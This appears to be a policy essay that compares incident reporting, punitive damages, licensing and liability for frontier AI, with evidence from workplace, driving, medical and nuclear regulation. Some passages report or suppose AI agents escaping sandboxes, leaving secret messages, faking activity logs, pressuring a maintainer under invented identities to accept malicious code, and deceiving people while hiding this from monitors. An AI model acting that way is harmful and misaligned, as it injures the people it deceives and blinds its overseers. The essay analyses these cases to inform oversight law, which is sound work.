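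Arnold and Llerena analysed the clause in July and found every part of it uncertain. The models might have deceived OpenAI or just used every means available, and the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide what they did. The exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because it covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking. (KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the act expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the wording is narrower than that.) Arnold and Llerena thought the increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest part to satisfy, since the breach caused limited financial loss and no physical injury.

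A report released after the state official spoke has removed some of the uncertainty. According to Mission Local, outside investigators reported in late August that OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which is strong evidence of deception. The breach arguably also showed an increased catastrophic risk, because a cyberattack without human oversight is one of the routes to catastrophe covered by the act. But a developer could reasonably have disagreed.

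A duty to send a short first report should not depend on proof that a model deceived anyone, because officials may need more information to find that out, as Arnold and Llerena point out. Arnold and Llerena would have developers report events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security.

"Unexpected" is vague too, and a broad definition could give a small office more trivial reports than it can handle. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Still, an unnecessary report takes the developer little work. The act requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. A wider definition is therefore worth having, and the state could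 ask for details when a report looked serious.

Several of the parties now want something like this. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI's risks and says California will need to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. In November, Newsom's administration recommended wider incident reporting in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

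### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil's proposal for punitive damages would make developers pay when a small accident reveals a risk of catastrophe.

In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part. It hides this from its operators and from a less capable but more trusted AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants very ill, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. That risk amounts to $2 billion, which is split among the 100 participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

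The idea can work against a judgment-proof company. In the running example, skipping the precaution raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. This adds only $100 million to the developer's expected losses, less than the $300 million it saves. If a small accident could also cost the developer all of its $100 billion, that threat alone would deter it, provided that skipping the precaution made the accident at least 0.3 points more likely. That is three times the rise in the chance of catastrophe, and small accidents can easily be that much more common than catastrophes.

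Weil concedes that his proposal depends on small harms coming before large ones, but sees no strong reason to expect otherwise. The events of 2026 partly support him. In November, the Governor's office referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. But the proposal needs an accident that causes a loss someone can sue over, and even the Hugging Face breach did little damage. The assumption is weaker for misuse, because a terrorist planning a biological attack has no reason to stage a small one first. Weil's own example also raises the possibility that a deceptive model might behave well until it could do more harm.

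Weil calls estimating the risk a formidable challenge for courts. They would also have to decide which probability to use. Suppose that before deployment there was a 2 percent chance that the trial system was deceptive, and a 10 percent chance that a deceptive system would cause a catastrophe. The product is Weil's 0.2 percent. Suppose also that deceptive systems always cause a small accident first, and that other systems never do. The developer would then have to pay only 2 percent of the time, so a $2 billion award would have an expected cost of only $40 million.

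To make the developer expect to pay the full $2 billion, the court would have to award $100 billion, or $1 billion to each participant. That is 10 percent of $1 trillion, the risk estimated after the accident has revealed that the system is deceptive. This award would deter properly, but it is fifty times the award based on the probability estimated before the accident, and it would take everything the developer in the running example owns.

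**The same precautions may not prevent both.** The hospital running the trial could have someone phone every volunteer to confirm that they had freely agreed to take part, which would prevent the lawsuits without making the system less deceptive. If the calls cost $5 million and curing the deception cost $300 million, the developer would do better to pay for the calls. Punitive damages would then make matters worse, because the danger would remain without the warning. Weil sees no strong reason to expect this mismatch either, but it seems quite likely for deception, since stopping a system from deceiving people in one setting is easier than making it honest.

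**Legal limits on punitive damages.** Courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and Weil admits that claimants could seldom prove either in a case about AI. He would have state courts or legislatures drop the requirement. The limit on the size of awards is harder to change because it comes from the US Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. Weil's punitive awards are 200 times the compensatory damages. At nine to one, the 100 participants could receive $90 million in total, less than 5 percent of the $2 billion.

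Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case, although it may consider the danger to them when judging how bad the conduct was. Almost everyone an AI catastrophe would kill is outside the case, so a legislature might do better to make the $2 billion a civil penalty payable to the state. That would also avoid giving $20 million to someone who lost $100,000, though a court could still strike the penalty down as excessive.

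### A near miss with no injury

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an accident in July 2026 that is harder for both kinds of law to handle. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In ten runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

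In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source software project and used invented identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, then investigated and found no resulting harm.

SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to report any of this. The incident involved no injury, so the clauses on theft, catastrophe and loss of control do not apply. The deception clause does not require harm, and the exception for evaluations might not have applied, since AISI was testing hacking, not deception. But the clause covers only a model that deceives its own developer to get around that developer's controls. Mythos 5 deceived strangers, and deceiving AISI would not have counted either.

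That is a poor place to draw the line. A model that deceives its developer is harder to supervise, so the legislature had good reason to include that case. But people outside the company also need to know if a model will invent identities to get malicious code accepted. AISI urges caution in interpreting the incident because it saw only a few such actions, under unusual conditions, and could not tell how far the model believed it was in a fictional test. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. These are good reasons not to punish anyone based on the incident alone, but they do not count against reporting it.

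Liability would not have helped either, because negligence and strict liability both require an injury. The maintainer lost some time, and GitHub, which hosted the project, had to help remove what the agent had left behind. Courts rarely award negligence damages for lost time or purely financial loss. Without a successful claim for ordinary damages, a jury could not award the punitive damages Weil proposes. His proposal addresses small harms, but a developer owes nothing for a near miss that injures nobody.

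If the maintainer had approved the code and it had done $100,000 of damage, the victims might have been able to sue, and Weil's proposal would have let them seek additional damages for the risk of a catastrophe. Yet the model and the test were equally dangerous whether or not the maintainer approved the code. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

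The victims would also have had to choose whom to sue. Anthropic trained the model, but AISI opened the internet connection and had no real-time monitoring of the runs. If courts made developers pay for accidents like this, developers might refuse to give outside testers models without safeguards, which would prevent the kind of test that exposed the behaviour.

### Why a developer might stay silent

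The public knows about the AISI incident because the institute chose to publish it, and other organisations may choose not to. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website.

Penalties for near misses give developers a reason not to report them. Suppose the penalty for a near miss is $10 million if the state learns of it, and the state discovers half of all unreported near misses. A developer that doesn't report can expect to lose $5 million, plus half of any fine for failing to report. Reporting is therefore cheaper only if that fine exceeds $10 million. If the state discovers only one in ten unreported near misses, the fine has to exceed $90 million.

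SB 53 caps the fine for failing to report an incident at $1 million. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report. The low cap matters less than it might, because the act sets no penalty for the incident itself. According to a California State Senate press release, it also creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. But a report might reveal that a large developer had broken its own safety framework, which is subject to a separate fine of up to $1 million. The act exempts incident reports from public records requests, but it doesn't stop the Attorney General from using them as evidence.

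Under Weil's proposal, a developer might owe $2 billion, which would give it a strong incentive to settle with the 100 participants and keep secret that its system had deceived them.

A company can also avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. California's deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that barely monitors its models will have little to report. Arnold and Llerena similarly warn that if a duty to report depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for one, a company has a reason to do it badly or skip it. OpenAI's proposal would address part of this by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents.

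### Aviation's protected reports

Aviation regulators faced the same problem in the 1970s. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

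The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA, which cannot punish them, has collected the reports instead. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can describe a near miss in confidence, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons.

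FAA rules limit punishment in two ways. The agency may not use reports made to NASA in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation from another source, it will waive the fine or suspension for someone who reported the event to NASA within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and if the FAA had not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The FAA can still put the violation on record.

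The confidential programme is voluntary, but aircraft operators must immediately notify federal accident investigators of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is injured. Frontier AI law could use the same combination. Developers would have to report incidents on a set list, including stolen model weights and escapes from a test environment, and could make protected reports about everything else.

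Confidentiality would be harder to achieve for AI. American aviation employs so many people that a report without names seldom identifies anyone, but only a few companies train frontier models, so readers could often guess which one a detailed report came from. Waiving penalties may also encourage developers less than it encourages pilots, who fear for their own licences. A developer may worry more about how customers and investors would react than about a fine.

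Whistleblower protection might therefore do more for the engineers who notice a near miss. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, but it covers only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also might not protect someone who saw a model behave alarmingly but could not yet say that it posed a catastrophic risk.

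The FAA's exceptions would be useful for AI too. If protection ended once someone was injured, victims could still sue, and courts could still award punitive damages where the law allowed them. A developer that ran a test like AISI's and harmed nobody could report it safely if the law treated the incident as inadvertent. Legislators would have to decide whether it should, because the developer would not have intended the attack but would have chosen to switch off the safeguards. They could also adapt the five-year condition so that a developer would lose its protection if it reported a danger, ignored it and let the same failure happen again. The first report would prove that the developer had known about the danger.

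## Evidence from other dangerous activities

No study has measured whether either trigger reduces harm from frontier AI. The laws are too new, and there have been no AI catastrophes to count. But for decades governments have inspected workplaces, set alcohol limits for drivers and made hospitals pay for their mistakes, and economists have tested how well these rules work. The main difficulty is finding out what would have happened without the rule. The best studies use cases where governments chose at random whom to inspect, or changed the law in some places but not others.

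### Workplace inspections

Safety inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has just been hurt there. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, so comparing a workplace before and after the visit overstates the inspection's effect. Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones understates it, because inspectors go to the more dangerous places. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which made a fairer comparison possible.

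In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones the agency had not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent relative to the comparison group, and their cost fell by 26 percent. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true fall in injuries could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 18 percent. In congressional testimony under the same title, Levine (2012) added that the improvement lasted at least five years. The inspected firms did not lose jobs or close more often, but the estimate for sales is compatible with anything from an 8 percent fall to a 9 percent rise.

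The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence only "moderate", though Levine likened it to a clinical trial. The inspecting agency had chosen firms at random, but the researchers did not know which other firms could have been chosen, so they had to pick the comparison group themselves. The two groups had similar injury trends beforehand, which makes a large error unlikely.

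A federal programme came closer to a real trial by using a lottery to choose which especially hazardous workplaces to inspect. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, the study covered 13,251 of these workplaces between 2001 and 2010, and those chosen had 3 percent fewer serious injuries over about four years than the others. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large about 7 percent of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5 percent standard. However, about a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected and about a quarter of the others were inspected within three years, so the comparison understates any effect of inspections.

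The same researchers, Johnson, Levine and Toffel, later estimated in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023) that an inspection itself reduced serious injuries by 9 percent over five years, or 2.4 injuries per inspection. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 for each serious injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on repairs. They also calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to prevent the most.

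These results support act-centred enforcement, but they do not establish deterrence, because an inspector may reduce injuries just by pointing out a hazard that the manager had missed. Levine acknowledged that the California study could not measure how the threat of a visit affected firms that never received one, and Shavell's argument for act-based sanctions depends on that threat. That limitation matters less for frontier AI, because a regulator with only a few developers to watch could visit them all.

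In the California study, Levine and colleagues counted workers' compensation claims instead of the injuries in employers' own logs, because inspectors often make firms keep better logs. In the late 1980s, federal regulators fined a few large companies millions of dollars for poor records, and reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. A law that makes AI developers report incidents will probably also raise the number reported at first, even if it makes the models safer, so an early rise would not show that the law had failed.

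### Alcohol limits for drivers

Blood alcohol limits are the most familiar example of a law that uses a measurable proxy for dangerous conduct. The proxy is a good one, because the odds of a fatal injury rise by a factor of about 1.74 with each additional 0.02 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood, according to research cited in *An evaluation of the effects of lowering blood alcohol concentration limits* (Haghpanahan, Lewsey and colleagues, 2018). No comparable figure links computing power to the odds of a catastrophe.

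It is less clear whether a stricter blood alcohol limit saves lives. By 2001, nineteen American states had set theirs at 0.08, usually down from 0.10. Eisenberg (2003) estimated that going from 0.10 to 0.08 reduced traffic deaths by about 2 percent. *Does setting limits save lives?* (Dee 2001) compared traffic deaths across states and years and found a larger reduction from the 0.08 laws, 7.2 percent in its preferred estimate. It predicted that nationwide adoption would prevent at least 1,200 deaths a year. But as Eisenberg pointed out, the 7.2 percent is the effect of having a 0.08 limit instead of no limit at all.

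Freeman (2007), in *Drunk driving legislation and traffic fatalities*, found no evidence that the 0.08 limit reduced deaths. A state's death rate in one year closely resembles its rate the year before, so twenty years of figures contain less independent information than they seem to, and standard statistical tests overstate the certainty of any effect. When Freeman corrected for this, the effect of the 0.08 limit disappeared, but the effect of another rule remained. Many states suspend a driver's licence administratively after a drink-driving arrest, without waiting for a conviction, and deaths fell where they did. This sanction is also act-centred and depends on a legal limit, but it is fast and hard to escape, which may be why it worked when a small change in the limit did not.

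Results from countries that went further, to 0.05, are just as mixed. Haghpanahan and colleagues studied Scotland and reviewed the earlier research.

| Place | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **New South Wales, 1980** | Before and after a cut from 0.08 to 0.05 | 8% fewer fatal accidents |
| **Queensland, 1982** | Before and after the same cut | 18% fewer fatal accidents |
| **15 European countries, 1991–2003** | Limits of 0.05 or lower against higher limits | 7.4% fewer deaths per distance driven, but only 4.3%, and not statistically significant, after allowing for random breath tests |
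| **Scotland, 2014** | The same cut, against England and Wales, which kept 0.08 | No fall in accidents, and a 7% rise relative to England and Wales |

The stricter limit seems unlikely to have caused more accidents, and the 7 percent may reflect some other difference between the countries. Haghpanahan and colleagues suggest that the change brought no benefit because Scotland did not add police enforcement or introduce random breath tests, so drivers had little reason to change their behaviour. A legislature that lowered a compute threshold for AI without providing staff to check compliance might get a similar result.

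The best evidence that the penalties themselves work comes from Washington State, where driving with a blood alcohol level over 0.08 is an offence and driving with a level over 0.15 is an aggravated offence. Drivers cannot control their blood alcohol to the third decimal place, and someone who tests at 0.079 is about as drunk and dangerous as someone who tests at 0.081, but only the second faces punishment for exceeding the limit. Hansen (2015), in *Punishment and Deterrence*, therefore compared drivers on either side of each limit, using 95,111 tests around the lower limit and 146,626 around the higher one.

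Drivers just over the 0.08 blood alcohol limit were about 2 percentage points less likely to be tested again in the next four years than drivers just under it, which Hansen calculates as a 17 percent drop. Crossing 0.15 reduced the likelihood by about 1 more point, or 9 percent. Jail time, fines and some other sanctions, such as licence suspensions, rose at both thresholds, and Hansen could not separate their effects. He also could not measure how many people the limit had stopped from ever driving drunk, which is probably the larger benefit and the one that matters most for a deterrent.

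The fall in reoffending at 0.15 is odd from an economist's point of view, because Washington bases the penalty for the next offence on how many offences a driver has already committed, not on whether the last one was aggravated. Drivers just over 0.15 therefore had little more to fear from another arrest than those just under it, yet they reoffended less. They seem to have learned from the harsher punishment they had already received. A developer could learn in the same way from a fine for skipping a safety test, but not much from a judgment that bankrupted it after a catastrophe.

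### Caps on damages for hospital mistakes

American patients can sue for injuries caused by negligent treatment. Many states have capped damages for pain, suffering and other losses without a price. A cap reduces what a hospital or doctor can expect to pay for a mistake but does not change how careful the law requires them to be. If the prospect of paying damages makes hospitals safer, a cap should make them less safe.

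*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable "adverse events" in hospitals rose by 10 to 15 percent in states that capped malpractice damages. The study compared hospitals in five states that adopted caps in the 2000s (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with those in 26 other states, using a federal health agency's indicators to count the events. The law-review site Jotwell describes an earlier version of the study. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a slightly higher figure of 16 percent, which the health-policy researcher Jack Needleman attributed to the most detailed research on the subject. The published study found the increase in certain non-fatal events, so it is not evidence that caps increase deaths.

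Even the results for non-fatal events call for caution, because they come from only five states, and something else may have changed in those states at about the same time. The indicators also depend on what hospitals record. If staff became more willing to record their mistakes because they feared lawsuits less, recorded events would rise without any change in safety. A 2015 draft of *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Black and Zabinski) itself described previous findings on malpractice liability as weak and often null.

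*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) reports one of the null results. Using hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008, it found that caps on damages had no statistically significant effect on avoidable admissions, cancer screening, injuries to mothers in childbirth, or deaths in hospital from conditions such as heart attacks and strokes. The estimate for those deaths is precise enough to make it unlikely that uncapped damages reduce the rate by more than about 2 percent.

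The two studies measure different things, so their results conflict less than they appear to. A threat of damages could, for example, make nurses more careful about infections without changing how many heart-attack patients survive. But the evidence for deterrence in medicine is clearly weaker than economic theory would suggest, and it is no stronger for driving. Jotwell's article counts nearly a dozen attempts to test whether tort law makes drivers more careful, with mixed results.

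Frakes and Jena convincingly explain the weak effect in medicine. Courts have generally judged doctors by what other doctors customarily do, so the profession largely sets its own standard. A doctor who follows custom has little to fear from a lawsuit, whether or not the state caps damages. They therefore also studied states that replaced local custom with a national standard. Care improved substantially where the national standard was higher than local custom, and did not get worse where it was lower.

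That finding probably matters more for AI than the size of the caps' effect. SB 1047 would have told courts to consider how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of similar developers. If courts treated industry custom as the test of reasonable care, even unlimited damages might do little to improve that custom. Courts do not have to defer to custom, and in 1932 one held a tugboat owner liable for lacking a working radio even though carrying one was not standard practice. But a legislature that relies on negligence has to consider the standard of care as well as the damages.

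None of this research can show what would happen without any liability, because caps reduced damages but did not end lawsuits. Doctors also usually carry insurance that pays most claims, which weakens the incentive researchers are trying to measure.

### Companies that cannot pay

Shavell's claim that judgment-proof companies take too little care has better support. Judson Boomhower tested it on Texas oil and gas producers in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). A producer that abandons a well is supposed to plug it, because an unplugged well can leak into groundwater. Small producers could avoid the cost by going bankrupt. From 2001, Texas required nearly all of them to buy a bond, a form of insurance that pays the state if the company does not clean up. Companies became subject to the requirement at different times, as they renewed their permits, so Boomhower could compare those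 already covered with those not yet covered.

Among small producers, environmental outcomes improved substantially and output fell. Most large producers did not change. In an earlier version of the paper, Boomhower estimated that about 5 percent of companies left the industry immediately, and these tended to be small firms with poor environmental records. The bond seems to have driven out some companies that were profitable only because someone else would pay for the damage they caused.

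In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied a change in the opposite direction. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. Courts in some parts of the country already gave parents strong protection, so the ruling made a difference only elsewhere. Akey and Appel found that affected subsidiaries increased their toxic emissions by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. The increase appears to come from lower spending on pollution-reducing equipment rather than higher production. This supports Shavell's suggestion of extending liability to parent companies, which could matter for an AI developer that belongs to a larger group.

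In both studies, the companies responded as the theory predicts, and Akey and Appel's result is not limited to tiny firms. But the harms were small compared with an AI catastrophe. A Texas bond was worth at most $250,000 for most producers, and large producers could already pay to plug their wells. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *Litigation and Regulation*, say that the judgment-proof problem applies mainly to small firms, but every frontier developer is small relative to a $1 trillion loss. An insurer that knows what it costs to plug a well can also set a sensible premium for the bond, which it could not easily do for a new model.

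### Few developers and no catastrophes

Researchers could do these studies because the harms were common. Thousands of workplaces have injuries every year, and Washington's police test tens of thousands of drivers. Suppose a safety law halved the number of AI catastrophes, and a researcher could compare two equally large groups of developers, one covered by the law and one not. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard, the researcher would need enough data to expect about 46 catastrophes in the group without the law and 23 in the group with it. No society would wait for that evidence, and there are too few developers to form the groups.

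Researchers will therefore have to study smaller events, such as escapes from test environments or thefts of model weights, and a law may affect these differently from catastrophes. A factory can reduce cuts and falls with gloves and guard rails and still have a badly designed pressure tank. Likewise, a developer could stop its models from leaking customers' data without making them less likely to help someone build a weapon.

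The findings about how people respond to rules apply to AI developers better than the percentages do. Accidents in Scotland did not fall when a stricter limit came without extra enforcement, and doctors did little more than the law required. The subsidiaries in Akey and Appel's study spent less on safety when their parent companies had less to lose. AI developers have similar reasons to behave in these ways, although competition to release the best model might make them respond less to a fine, and public attention might make them respond more.

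A regulator could also follow the example of the workplace lotteries by choosing at random which models, or which internal uses of a model, get an outside audit, then comparing how many faults staff and users later find in each group. The groups would still be small because there are only a few developers, but each company uses its models for many projects. The comparison would have to allow for the fact that auditors, like factory inspectors, will find faults that would otherwise go unrecorded.

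### Nuclear licensing

Nuclear power resembles frontier AI more closely than drink-driving does. Only a few companies run reactors, the worst accidents are very rare, and one such accident could do more damage than the reactor's owner could pay for. The United States regulates reactors mainly through an act-centred rule. Nobody may build or operate one without a licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor to shut down before it has hurt anyone.

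American commercial reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without a large release of radiation. Even the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 released little. By the rule of three, this record rules out only a risk of a large release above about one in 1,300 per reactor per year. For a fleet of about 95 reactors, that would still allow a large release every 14 years or so. We also cannot tell from this record how much of the safety is due to licensing rather than good engineering or the owners' fear of losing an expensive plant, because there are no unlicensed commercial reactors for comparison.

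Because nuclear accidents are rare, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) measures smaller problems, such as fires and workers' exposure to radiation. When some states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of US reactors to independent companies that kept more of the profit from running them. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

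This is encouraging for people who think a licensing system can keep profit-seeking companies safe, but it doesn't test licensing, because the same regulator supervised both groups throughout. A reactor also earns nothing while it is shut down after a fault, so its owner had a commercial reason to prevent faults. An AI developer that delays a release to fix a model may lose customers to a rival, which gives it a commercial reason not to delay.

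Critics such as Weil blame safety regulation for stopping companies from building reactors. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined five decades of American data and found that later plants of the same design tended to cost more to build than the first, even though costs normally fall as builders gain experience.

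Eash-Gates and colleagues blame safety rules for only part of the rise in costs. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which is meant to keep radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, partly because of safety regulations and partly because of low productivity on building sites. Critics can answer that regulators also add to indirect expenses when they change a requirement halfway through construction and workers have to wait for new drawings. However, utilities were already cancelling orders in the mid-1970s, before Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected.

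So licensing probably accounts for some of the decline in building, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of it, or how much it improved safety. Both answers would still omit deaths from the coal and gas that utilities burned in place of reactors that were never built. Air pollution from those fuels kills people every year, so a rule that made each reactor safer could still have increased total deaths.

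## How current AI laws and bills combine the triggers

Three US states require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and the EU also requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks. Most of these duties apply whether or not a model has harmed anyone. Neither the United States nor the EU requires a licence for frontier models, although American law requires one for nuclear reactors. Members of Congress have drafted bills that would let officials stop a dangerous model, but none has become law.

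### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers any company that trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, but its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, decide whether their safeguards are adequate and protect their models' weights. According to Gluck, the framework has to cover models that only the company's own staff use, and large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks every three months. Every developer the law covers must also publish a report on each new model by the time of its release.

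California's Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that publishes no framework or breaks its own, without showing that anyone was hurt. Here SB 53 is stricter than the final text of SB 1047, which tied most penalties on developers to harm or imminent risk. But SB 53 demands much less of developers, since it sets no minimum level of safety and, as Gluck notes, does not explicitly require any specific test. A developer with a cautious framework can therefore break the law by doing something that a rival with a laxer framework may do legally.

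The penalties are also small. A developer whose framework promised the $300 million precaution from the running example could skip it and risk a fine of at most $1 million per violation. Bad publicity might cost the developer more, but then most of the deterrence would come from the public promise.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a ban similar to one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislative leaders to rewrite it. KPMG explains that New York governors can negotiate such changes, called chapter amendments, which go through the legislature as a separate bill. The amendments removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53.

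Proposals to require outside evaluation met the same resistance. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS's comparison of nine approaches to governing frontier AI, reports that New York's legislators dropped the requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. CSIS concludes that states have passed laws that resemble what companies already do, while the most demanding proposals have failed.

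The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and is still somewhat tougher than SB 53. The penalty for a repeated violation can reach $3 million, and the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction. If a developer promised in its framework not to release a model that failed a certain test, a court could presumably enforce that promise.

A large developer also may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without registering its owners and contact details. This trigger clearly covers training, but the developer only has to file a form and pay a share of the programme's costs. The penalty is $1,000 a day, so a company that trained a model for six months without registering would owe about $180,000.

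Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, enacted in mid-2026, closely follows the other two states' laws but keeps the audits they dropped. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed its framework, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. This makes it easier to detect when a developer hasn't followed its framework, but a developer with a lax framework can still pass the audit.

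### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce risks as well as describe them. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing this risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. According to CSIS, these systemic risks include large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights, which the American state laws leave out.

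These duties have applied since August 2025, though developers whose models were on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion. That fine would deter the company from skipping the $300 million precaution if it expected more than a one in five chance of paying. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model, before any harm occurs.

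The AI Act is weaker on models that never reach customers. It generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the EU market. But under the Commission's guidelines, the duty to manage systemic risk lasts for a model's whole life, starting with its main training run, so a developer that plans to sell a model in Europe has good reason to assess it early. A company that uses a model only internally usually falls outside the act, however capable the model is.

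The EU's revised Product Liability Directive adds an outcome-based trigger. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer an injury, property damage or a loss of personal data must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their loss, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The right to claim generally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

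Only individuals can claim under the directive. If Alder's model shut down part of a European power grid, the families of anyone killed could sue, but the power company would need another legal basis to recover its own losses. A developer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time of release, although member states can remove this defence for some products. The defence could matter a great deal for AI, because researchers are still learning how to find dangerous faults in models.

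### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In June 2026 they released a discussion draft of a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It also dealt with fraud, AI education and data centres' energy use (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to back a bill.

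Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that the two representatives turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before its current term ends in early January 2027.

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) groups developers by size, and each group also has the duties of the groups above it in the table.

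| Developer | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier** | Any size, if it has trained or begun to train a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report incidents, usually within 72 hours |
| **Large** | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly audits; registration; regular reports on internal use |
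| **Very large** | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Continuing assessment by an independent organisation that the government has licensed |

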